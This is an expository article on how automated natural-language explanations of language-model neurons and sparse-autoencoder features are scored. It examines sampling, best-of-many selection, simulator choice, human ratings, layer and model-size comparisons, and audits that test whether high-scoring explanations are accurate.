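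One feature fired on "buffer" but also on "buff", "buffet" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the strongest excerpts, it described only buffers, as things that separate or protect, and the explanation scored 0.74 in detection. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and the explanation scored 0.93. Another feature fired most strongly on descriptions of food. The strongest excerpts led to an explanation about food that scored 0.89. Excerpts from the whole range led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to guessing. A researcher using only one sampling method would wrongly mark one of these features as hard to explain.

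OpenAI raised scores further by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 proposes possible counterexamples, the procedure runs them through the subject model, and GPT-4 rewrites the explanation using the real activations. For the invented weight neuron, GPT-4 might propose "wait 20 minutes", which does not activate the neuron, and the revised explanation could then exclude units of time. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the average gain. A top-and-random set would understate the gain because it often fails to penalise over-broad explanations.

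### Keeping the best of many attempts

An explainer that works from the same neuron several times writes a different explanation each time, and the scores can be far apart. Choi and colleagues show five explanations for one neuron in Llama's last layer:

| Explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
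| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

The average of the five is 0.25. A researcher who generated a single explanation would probably conclude that the neuron has no simple description, although it has a fairly good one.

Because scores vary between explanations of the same neuron, Transluce had GPT-4o mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons and kept the one that scored best in simulation. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini (trained it further) to produce these highest-scoring explanations directly. The tuned explainer wrote 25 explanations for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and Transluce again kept the best. Llama's neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so the method explains the two directions separately.

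The average score of the best explanation rises quickly over the first few attempts and then flattens. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law to the results for up to 25 attempts, and the fit correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50. They estimate that the original GPT-4o mini would need 150 attempts to match what the tuned version achieves with 50. Because a score depends on how many attempts the researchers made, two averages are comparable only if the number of attempts was the same.

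Choosing the highest-scoring explanation also inflates its score, because some explanations happen to fit the excerpts used to choose them. Choi and colleagues checked this on 100 neurons by rescoring the chosen explanations on new excerpts. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average, and the new score was often lower.

On the fresh excerpts, the tuned explainer's explanations averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert, a member of the research team, was the one of four whose explanations for a few neurons had scored consistently higher. This expert explained 100 neurons, wrote about three explanations for each, and could revise them after seeing the simulator's score.

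OpenAI had found the opposite in 2023, when people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Better explainers may account for some of the change, but the comparison was also uneven. The automatic method made 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert made three, and it had been trained on explanations that the same kind of simulator had scored highly. The result shows that an automatic search can find higher-scoring explanations than an expert working for a few minutes per neuron, but it is weaker evidence that those explanations are more accurate.

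### Changing the simulator

The scores of 0.61 and 0.55 come from a simulator that Transluce fine-tuned for the task. Transluce also scored the same explanations using OpenAI's method with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that it prompted but did not fine-tune. The automatic explanations then averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. Changing the simulator lowered both averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the automatic and expert explanations.

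Transluce trained its own simulator because the prompted one was too slow for this many explanations. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth of the size of the prompted simulator, and trained it to read an explanation followed by plain text and predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. This training needs accurate explanations, but identifying them requires a simulator, so the team first trained a simulator on randomly chosen explanations. It then used that simulator to find the best explanation for each neuron in a new set, and trained the final simulator on those explanations.

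The tuned simulator may produce higher scores because it is better at applying an explanation to text, in which case the prompted simulator's scores were too low. It may also have learned what Llama's neurons usually do when an explanation contains certain words, which a human reader would not know. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and warn that the tuned simulator could favour explanations that people find harder to interpret.

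Paulo and colleagues changed the scoring model for SAE features while keeping the explanations fixed. The median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median fuzzing scores were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76, so the choice between the two stronger models mattered less than it did for simulation. EleutherAI had claimed that less capable models give reliable fuzzing and detection scores. The figures support this for Llama 70B, but Llama 8B gave the same explanations noticeably lower scores.

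OpenAI's simulators also improved with size, but according to Atkinson and Feucht they still performed worse than humans. Some of GPT-2 XL's low average score must therefore come from the simulator misapplying explanations that a person could have used correctly.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

*NeuronScope* (January 2026) uses agents to split a polysemantic neuron into its meanings and refine an explanation for each. In each round, a refinement agent receives the earlier explanations with their scores and writes eight new candidates. The simulator scores them, and the best one goes into the next round, for up to five rounds. The tests covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, for four layers in each of three models.

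The paper compares the full method with a version that splits the neuron but skips the refinement. The table shows the results averaged over the four layers of each model.

| Subject model | Meanings per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.404 | 0.456 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.527 | 0.613 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.474 | 0.573 | 0.099 |

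These gains measure only the effect of refinement, because both versions split the neurons. The abstract claims higher correlations than methods that write a single explanation, but the paper's comparison with such a method shows only the wording of the explanations, without scores. The paper also defines the target for each explanation as the text that belongs to its own meaning. This is easier than predicting everything the neuron does, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from OpenAI or Transluce.

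Some of the gain may come from selection. Refinement picks the best of up to 40 candidates, and the paper's definition of its score suggests that it reports results on the same validation text it uses for picking. When Choi and colleagues picked from 25 candidates, they found that scores differed by 0.04 between the excerpts used for selection and fresh ones. A similar bias would account for most of Llama's gain and less than half of Qwen's.

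The split also may not always find separate meanings. Transluce's method described a neuron in Llama's layer 5 as firing on certain American towns, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* gives three explanations for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of any populated places in the world. These look like narrower and broader versions of one meaning. The last is much broader than Transluce's description, but this would hardly lower its score if the scoring set contained few other place names.

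### What this means for comparing models

A model-level score is best read as a lower bound on how well the model's neurons can be explained, because a neuron that scores 0.2 may have a description that would score 0.8, as the "ab" neuron shows. The bound applies only to the excerpts used for scoring, and choosing the best explanation by its score on those same excerpts can inflate the reported score.

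Write *c* for the average score that the best short descriptions would reach with a reader who applies them correctly, and *s* for the amount by which the actual explainer and simulator fall short. For models A and B, the difference in measured averages is

*m*_A − *m*_B = (*c*_A − *c*_B) − (*s*_A − *s*_B)

A comparison between the models is fair if their shortfalls are equal, since the second bracket is then zero. Using the same explainer and simulator for both models does not guarantee this, because one model's neurons may be harder for that explainer to describe. For example, they might respond to grammar or code that the explainer handles badly, while the other model's neurons respond mostly to single words.

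In *NeuronScope*, refining the explanations raised Qwen's average score by 0.099 and Llama's by 0.052, which widened the gap between the two models from 0.070 to 0.117. Before refinement, Llama's layer 20 scored slightly higher than Qwen's layer 18 (0.464 against 0.461), but afterwards it scored lower (0.516 against 0.562). Neither model had changed, and both were scored with the same agents and simulator. The simulator was a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may suit some subject models better than others.

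Improvements can also raise scores more for neurons that are already easier to explain. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, the Summary prompt raised the average score by 0.029 for random neurons and by 0.051 for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. If one model has more of these easier neurons, a better prompt will widen its lead in average score.

Comparing scores from different papers is even riskier. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151 for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL, against 0.61 for their own sample of Llama neurons. This doesn't mean that Llama's neurons are four times as interpretable. The same Llama neurons averaged 0.38 with a prompted simulator, and that score still benefited from 25 attempts per neuron and a scoring set with 20 strong excerpts for every five random ones. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the text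 or the explainers.

The explainers in these experiments are also older models. *NeuronScope* used GPT-4o, and the other studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If stronger explainers raise scores more for some subject models than for others, as refinement did, using current models could change the rankings as well as the averages.

### Whether people agree with the scores

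A high simulation score shows that one language model could use an explanation another wrote, but the explanation might work through associations that mean nothing to a person. OpenAI tested for this by having people evaluate explanations. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, though their notes don't include the sample size or how strong the preference was.

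Lee and colleagues had five members of their own team rate explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons because they considered the task too difficult for crowdsourced raters. OpenAI had used contractors. For each neuron, a rater saw OpenAI's display of its activations and five unlabeled explanations, one from each prompt, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each explanation was good. Each person rated one neuron per layer, giving 240 evaluations for each prompt. The raters saw only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, and the simulation scores in the table come from neurons selected the same way.

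| Prompt | GPT-3.5: simulation | GPT-3.5: rating | GPT-4: simulation | GPT-4: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, the scores and the ratings ranked the prompts in nearly the same order, with Summary first and the original prompt last. With GPT-4, the prompts differed too little to rank.

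For every prompt, the raters gave GPT-4's explanations higher marks than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4's explanations got lower simulation scores. The simulator belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, so it may have worked better with explanations worded the way GPT-3.5 words them, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The comparison is also loose, because the raters never saw the two explainers' work side by side and the samples of neurons were different. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small gain in simulation score as proof that one explainer is better than another.

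On average, raters agreed that GPT-4's explanations were good, even though these explanations scored only about 0.22 in simulation. A person can call an explanation good because it names the right theme, but a high simulation score requires predicting the right tokens and roughly the right activation strengths. Raters could still tell bad explanations from good ones. For a neuron in layer 42, Lee and colleagues give five explanations that GPT-4 wrote with only the prompt varied, and their average ratings range from 2.6 to 4.8. The lowest-rated explanation described conversational idioms, and the highest-rated described phrases that express an evaluation or judgement.

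Paulo and colleagues had people judge explanations of 81 SAE features against 700 passages, with at least five passages per feature. The raters chose one of four options, which ranged from the explanation being "not related to the text" to it describing the activation of the tokens. The researchers compared each feature's average rating with its automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

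If ratings and scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 means that the two agree on which of two features has the better explanation about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That makes scores useful for sorting a long list of features, but a single feature's score can easily mislead. The correlation also comes from features that the same team scored with the same method, so it does not establish that people would agree with a ranking of two subject models by their average scores.

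People and scores can also disagree because the people have seen too little. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE features that don't fire on some of the cases they appear to cover, because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a feature for words that start with S might not fire on "short" or "small". Someone who sees only passages where the feature fires would give the top rating to the explanation "words starting with S". If the scoring text included "short", a simulator given the same explanation would wrongly predict activity there, and the resulting lower score would be more accurate than the person's rating.

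## Scores compared across layers, model sizes and kinds of unit

Researchers can also keep the explainer, simulator and excerpts fixed and change what they explain. In 2023, OpenAI did this with the layers of GPT-2 XL and with subject models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall in deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI said its technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists the drop in scores for larger models among the method's critical limitations.

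### How a fall with depth becomes a fall with size

Suppose a model has four layers of equal width, with average scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Its model-level score is 0.225. A larger model has the same four layers and four more of the same width that score 0.10 each. Its model-level score is 0.1625, which is 28 per cent lower, although it has all the explainable neurons of the smaller model.

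Comparing the models layer by layer avoids this only if the researcher pairs the right layers. Pairing them by number shows no difference, since the first four layers are identical. Pairing them by relative depth, meaning a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers, matches each layer of the small model with two of the large one.

| Part of the stack | Four-layer model | Eight-layer model |
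|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Second quarter | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Third quarter | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Last quarter | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The larger model now scores lower in every quarter. The four gaps average 0.0625, the same as the gap between the two model-level scores. The average gap and the model-level gap are always equal when layers have equal width, so matching layers by relative depth shows where a gap lies but can't remove it.

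If a larger model does the same work as a smaller one in more steps, it is better to match their layers by relative depth than by number. For example, a four-layer model might score 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and an eight-layer model 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Both average 0.225 and have the same scores in each quarter of their depth, but pairing layers by number would make the larger model look more interpretable in layers 2 to 4. The choice also matters for real models, because layer 10 is near the end of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but about a fifth of the way through GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Publishing both models' full curves of scores by layer is safer than choosing one pairing and averaging.

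Larger models are also wider, but width may raise scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes detection scores for three ordinary dense models that differ in the width of their feed-forward layers. GPT-4o mini wrote and tested descriptions of 100 random neurons per model, with 20 held-out examples for each. Average accuracy was 0.565 at a width setting of 1, 0.605 at 4 and 0.667 at 32. These scores are low, and detection is a different test from simulation, but the results show that adding neurons to a layer doesn't necessarily make the average neuron harder to describe.

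A study that collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models found that larger networks and larger training sets did not make the units more interpretable. This is a weaker result than the steep fall with scale that OpenAI saw in language models.

### The token-lookup baseline

OpenAI compared its scores in each layer with a baseline that uses no explanation. For each neuron, a lookup table stores the average activation on every token in the vocabulary. The baseline predicts the neuron's activation on new text as the average for the current token, ignoring the words before it. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write explanations from the top entries in this table and included their scores in the comparison.

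The table makes a useful yardstick because a token's average activation is the best prediction that anyone can make from the token alone. Its correlation with the real activations is

*r*_table = √[ variance of the token averages / total variance of the activations ]

where the first variance counts each token as often as it occurs. The formula is exact on the text that supplied the averages. On new text the score is somewhat lower, because the averages for rare tokens come from only a few cases.

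Suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text, "grams" appears twice, both times as a weight, and "pounds" appears four times, twice as a weight and twice as money. The invented neuron for units of weight has an activation of 6 on the four weights and 0 everywhere else, so the table stores averages of 6 for "grams" and 3 for "pounds".

| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| "The words grams and pounds" | 0.82 |
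| Lookup table | 0.87 |
| "Units of weight", applied correctly in context | 1.00 |

An explanation that only names words can't score higher than the table on this text, however well the simulator applies it. If GPT-4's explanation does score higher, the simulator must be using something about the context. When the table scores much higher than the explanation, the explainer or the simulator has missed a pattern in single words. That is a failure of the method, and it is little evidence of whether the neuron has a simple function.

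The table should be hardest to beat in the earliest layers, where neurons have combined the least information from different words. This fits earlier work on BERT, a Google language model, cited in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024). In that work, the first layers responded more to properties of single words, and the later layers more to the grammar and meaning of sentences. The table's score should therefore fall with depth, and if GPT-4's score fell over the same layers, that would be partly because single words are less informative there.

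Researchers can also find interesting neurons by looking for those that the table predicts badly. Bills and colleagues credit Dan Mossing with finding many non-trivial neurons through comparisons with token baselines, including neurons that respond to similes.

### Why later layers may score lower

Neurons in later layers may be more polysemantic, which would make a single short explanation fit them less well. If this were the main reason scores fall in later layers, units that researchers built to have a single meaning should score about as well there as in early layers.

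The evidence on SAE features is divided. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for these features, found that interpretability was highest in middle layers such as 10 and 15 and did not fall steadily from the first layer. It measures how strongly features separate contrasting texts and how independent the features are, and it doesn't use simulation. That difference in method alone may explain why its curve differs from OpenAI's.

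The other result comes from BERT. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment with Summarize and Score (SASC), in which a language model summarises the short phrases that most strongly activate a unit, then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is the rise in the unit's average response to that text, in standard deviations. The units were entries in a sparse dictionary, a forerunner of SAE features, and their scores still got worse in later layers. So scores can fall with depth even without polysemantic neurons, unless the dictionary entries themselves mixed several meanings.

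Some neurons that look polysemantic may also have a single function that can be seen only in their effect on the output. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, researchers have found neurons in later layers that raise the probability of one particular next token. Different attention heads activate such a neuron in different contexts, so the excerpts that activate it most strongly would look like a mixture of unrelated subjects, even though its effect is the same each time.

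OpenAI's explanations also leave out a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. The omission doesn't lower the score here, because the input pattern is simple, but it does when a neuron fires on varied inputs and has a simple effect on the output.

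Pichat and colleagues list, among the neurons that OpenAI found in GPT-2 XL, one that fires when the next word is likely to be "from". Such a neuron might fire on "different", "apart", "suffering" and "borrowed", which share no subject for an explainer to identify. Even if the explainer identified the pattern, the simulator would still have to predict at each word whether "from" was coming, because it reads the excerpt from left to right and hasn't yet reached the next token. Its predictions would also have to match those of GPT-2, which predicts text much less accurately than GPT-4.

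Several other results suggest that models contain output neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that lowers the probability of any whole number between 1700 and 2050, in effect suppressing years. It also describes neurons that change the entropy of the next-token distribution, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A short phrase about the input text seems unlikely to predict an entropy neuron's activations.

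In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Neurons for "capital" and "state" appeared as early as layers 0 to 4, and neurons for Dallas in layers 0 and 5. The neurons that pushed the model to say a capital were in layers 17 to 23, and those that pushed it to say "Austin" were in layers 30 and 31. The researchers picked these 23 neurons by hand from 257, so the full set may be less neatly sorted by layer, but the pattern is what one would expect if earlier neurons read the input and later ones prepare the output.

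One neuron in layer 23 shows the difference between describing a neuron by its inputs and by its outputs. Transluce's automatic description, based on inputs, is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By scaling the neuron's activation up and down, Arora and colleagues could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Transluce's description is correct and useful, so an output neuron can have a good input description when the contexts that lead to its output are alike.

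Long context is a weaker explanation than it first appears. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, but OpenAI ran 64-token excerpts through it on their own, so the neuron had no more context than the explainer did. However, such short excerpts prevent a neuron that responds to, say, the subject of a long document from behaving as it normally would, and its strongest activations on them may be accidental. Transluce's scores have the same limitation, because Choi and colleagues used excerpts of similar length, with 65 tokens of web text after a fixed 30-token prefix.

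Context-sensitive neurons don't have to be in deep layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) traces such neurons in GPT-2 Small to attention heads in the first layer that spread their attention broadly over the preceding text. Many context-sensitive neurons can also be described in a few words. Pichat and colleagues' list for GPT-2 XL includes a neuron that fires on "together" only after "get", one for "had" in hypothetical sentences, and one for a break in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5. For such descriptions to score well, the explainer has to include the condition and the simulator has to apply it.

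The remaining possibility is that language models are better at explaining and simulating patterns in single words. SASC provides some evidence that this is not the full explanation, because it has no simulator and still found lower scores in later BERT layers. But SASC starts from short phrases, so it would also favour units that respond to single words. Word-level patterns also exist in deep layers, such as Transluce's neuron for "ab" fragments in Llama's last layer.

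The cleanest test would have people simulate both early and late neurons. If their advantage over the language model grew with depth, the simulator would account for part of the fall in scores. OpenAI found that people simulate better overall, but that result doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the simulator. Until someone separates these causes, a lower score in layer 40 than in layer 5 is evidence that short input descriptions work less well in layer 40, but much weaker evidence that the layer has no describable structure.

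### Optimised directions

OpenAI also scored a different kind of unit, called a direction, within the same layer. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer, and its activation on a token is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest.

The search starts from a random direction, which GPT-4 explains and simulates in the usual way. The procedure then holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction's weights to raise the correlation between simulated and actual activations, which works because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights. GPT-4 explains and simulates the new direction, and the cycle repeats. In layer 10 the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718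 is higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of neurons.

The search results are strong evidence that layer 10 contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, and that low neuron scores are partly due to using neurons as the unit. They don't show that the layer as a whole is interpretable. The search looks for high-scoring directions, while the 0.147 is an average over neurons that weren't chosen for being easy to explain. Separate searches could also find the same easy concept, and a few high-scoring directions might account for little of what the layer does.

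The optimisation can also fit noise. When the simulated activations are fixed, finding the best direction is a linear regression with 6,400 weights. On a set of 640 tokens, that many weights can usually match any pattern of simulated activations perfectly, even a meaningless one. An optimised direction's score is therefore informative only on excerpts that were not used to optimise it.

### SAE features against neurons

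Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without using the score. In 2023 researchers applied OpenAI's procedure to Pythia-70M, a very small model, and compared SAE features with neurons, random directions and directions found by two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions that are as statistically independent as possible. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five excerpts that strongly activated the unit, and GPT-3.5 simulated activations on five other such excerpts and five random ones. The researchers scored 40 to 150 units of each kind.

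In the feed-forward layer tested, the SAE features scored higher than every alternative. The dictionary had 2,048 entries, the same as the number of neurons, so the higher scores weren't due to having more features. The first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest scored no higher than neurons.

An autoencoder also applies a threshold that sets weak activations to zero, which could make its features look cleaner than raw neurons. When the researchers added a similar threshold to random directions, the top-and-random scores did not noticeably improve. Without the threshold, the features still had higher top-and-random scores than neurons and random directions, but they were almost useless for predicting activations in random text. Most of the advantage in top-and-random scores therefore came from the directions themselves.

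A high rank among these units didn't mean a high score. One feature scored 0.38 for the explanation "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". In one excerpt it activated at 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", so a slightly broader explanation would probably have scored better.

The result differed in the residual stream, the running total to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. On the combined set of top and random excerpts, the average SAE feature scored no higher than a single coordinate of the stream. When the researchers scored the top and random excerpts separately, the SAE features beat every alternative on both.

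The reversal happens because some coordinates stay highly active throughout an excerpt. Several were active throughout text that was mostly numbers, and explanations such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" were enough to distinguish those excerpts from random ones. These explanations did not account for why the activation was higher on one number than on the next, but they still raise the combined score because they match the excerpt means.

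If a coordinate's activations average 5 in the strong excerpts and 0 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a simulator that predicts only those two averages scores 0.93 on the combined set. Researchers who reported only the combined score would have concluded that autoencoders don't help in the residual stream.

Later work on larger models found that features scored much higher than other units. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, used a modified version of OpenAI's method on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with GPT-4o mini predicting the activations. Features from the residual stream after the feed-forward part scored about 0.6 on average, roughly four times as high as neurons. In the 9B model, features of the feed-forward activations scored about 0.64, twice as high as directions from ICA, the best of the older methods.

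The fourfold ratio depends partly on how Chen and colleagues selected units. They used statements of fact as prompts and kept every unit whose activation passed a set fraction of the highest activation on that prompt. A single fact can activate 20 or more neurons but fewer features, so the neuron average includes more weakly active units, which tend to score lower. To correct for this, they ranked units by activation and scored them one at a time. The most active features then scored about 0.7, while neurons stayed below 0.4. This lead is clear but smaller than the averages suggest, and it applies to units that are active on factual statements.

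A higher score also doesn't make SAE features the better unit for every purpose. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, the small sets of units that carry out a task inside a model. On subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), about 200 feed-forward neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they treated the outputs of the feed-forward layers as neurons. Circuits built from the hidden activations, which are the neurons OpenAI scored, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs.

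Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts, so an average score over a layer's neurons covers everything the layer computes. An average over autoencoder features omits the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because that part has no feature to explain or score.

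## Tests of whether high-scoring explanations are true

Comparing layers, models or kinds of unit by their scores only makes sense if high-scoring explanations tend to be accurate. Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using the highest-scoring explanations that OpenAI had released for GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent of the model's total, had a score of at least 0.8. The researchers drew 300 of these at random and tested whether each neuron fires on the text its explanation describes and whether the model uses the neuron to handle that concept.

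### Precision and recall of 300 explanations

Huang and colleagues read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the description and on nothing else. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

To find false positives, where the text fits the explanation but the neuron does not activate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or short phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find missed activations, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each string fitted the explanation. For explanations about spelling, they used a short program instead, because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

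The team computed precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) over these strings and combined them as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not in one that began with "Thursday". The paper's appendix has a closer analysis of a neuron with the same explanation, presumably the same one. This neuron consistently fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed were ones that did not follow "on". Its firing seems to depend as much on the preposition as on the day of the week.

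As an invented example, say this neuron fired on 13 of the 20 sentences about days and on 13 strings that were not days. Precision would be 13/20, or 0.65, recall would be 13/26, or 0.50, and F1 would be 0.57. The actual averages over the 300 explanations were close to these, at 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. When the team paired neurons with explanations of other neurons at random, F1 was 0.00. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but on average they were wrong on roughly a third of the words they covered and missed half of the strings that made the neuron fire.

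The team also fitted a linear probe to each neuron, which for a single neuron amounts to choosing the best activation cut-off. F1 rose only to 0.60, so counting every activation above zero explains little of the error, even though it may seem unfair to explanations written from a neuron's strongest excerpts.

The recall figure is harder to apply to ordinary text because it depends on the mix of test sentences. If the invented test had included 26 strings that were not days instead of 13, recall would have been 0.33 for the same neuron and explanation. Precision has a similar limit because GPT-3.5 chose the words that fit the explanation without regard to how common they are.

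Among the 300 explanations, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. All of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1. Such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the result does not show that the score is uninformative across the whole model. But an explanation scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82. An explanation can score high despite many false alarms because top-and-random sets rarely contain the text that would reveal them.

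Explanations about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The researchers inspected 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's firings and found at least six in which the neuron also fired on the opposite of the described concept. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron reacted about as strongly when the researchers replaced "negligible" with "drastic" and "minor" with "major", so the explanation covered only half of a pattern about the size of changes. In most cases, the missed firings formed coherent concepts unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

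Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording in the explanations. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pasta, or only cheese and tomato. A simulator implicitly applies one reading, and GPT-3.5 may have applied another when it built the test sentences.

### Swapping activations between sentences

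A neuron can respond to days of the week without the model using its activation for anything that depends on the day. To test whether the model uses the activation, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, in which they replaced activations from one sentence with activations from another.

One of their tasks has GPT-2 XL continue a text that says yesterday was Wednesday and ends with "Today is", so the correct next word is "Thursday". A second text names a different day, say Monday, which makes the correct answer "Tuesday". The researchers record the neurons' activations on the second text, then run the first text again with those values in place of the original ones. If those neurons supply the day to the rest of the model, the answer should change from "Thursday" to "Tuesday". The researchers measure causal effect as the share of text pairs in which the answer changes as expected.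 Each task used 256 pairs, built from at least 30 words or phrases on which GPT-2 XL answered correctly.

The researchers swapped sets of neurons grouped by concept, such as numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, and the paper gives no separate result for the "days of the week" neuron. Together, the sets cover about 80,000 explanations. For each concept, the researchers ranked neurons in three ways: by the GPT-4 score of a matching explanation, by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, and at random. They then swapped between 1 and 100 per cent of the neurons, starting from the top of each ranking.

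Neurons chosen by OpenAI's explanations had about the same causal effect as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the explanations still did far worse than the ranking by activations. That ranking worked well, especially in the first layer, where the top 20 per cent of neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect, so the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks.

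For the "days of the week" neuron, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because time expressions make up only 0.3 per cent of the explanations, or about 19 neurons in an average layer of 6,400. The smallest swap covered 64 neurons, so most of them would have had explanations about something else. The result is stronger evidence for verbs, at 9 per cent of explanations, and locations, at 4 per cent, because the smallest swaps could consist entirely of neurons with matching explanations. Swapping these neurons still did no better than swapping random ones.

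The team also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. The explanations could still be true descriptions of the inputs each neuron responds to, since many neurons can carry the same information and the others would preserve the answer. The result doesn't hold for every model and method. Arora and colleagues later changed Llama's answers by scaling a single neuron up and down, which can push its activation further than a swap does.

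### OpenAI's claim and its ablation score

The audit tested and contradicted a stronger interpretation of the scores than OpenAI's own. OpenAI said that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, which allows for other behaviour at lower activations. Its announcement warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text used for scoring, "since they are simply describing a correlation". It also listed polysemantic neurons and the neglect of downstream effects as limits, and the team had noticed that explanations were overly broad. Later researchers have often relied on the stronger interpretation. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, takes a higher average score across a model's neurons to suggest better overall interpretability.

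OpenAI's own causal measure was the ablation score, 1 − *D*ₛ/*D*ₘ, where *D*ₛ is the change in the model's output when the neuron's activations are replaced with simulated values, and *D*ₘ is the change when they are replaced with their mean. Atkinson and Feucht specify that each change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's altered and normal next-token predictions, averaged over token positions. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. If *D*ₛ is 0.002 and *D*ₘ is 0.008, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008, or 0.75. If *D*ₛ is 0.010 and *D*ₘ is still 0.008, the score is −0.25, and the simulated values preserve the model's output less well than a constant.

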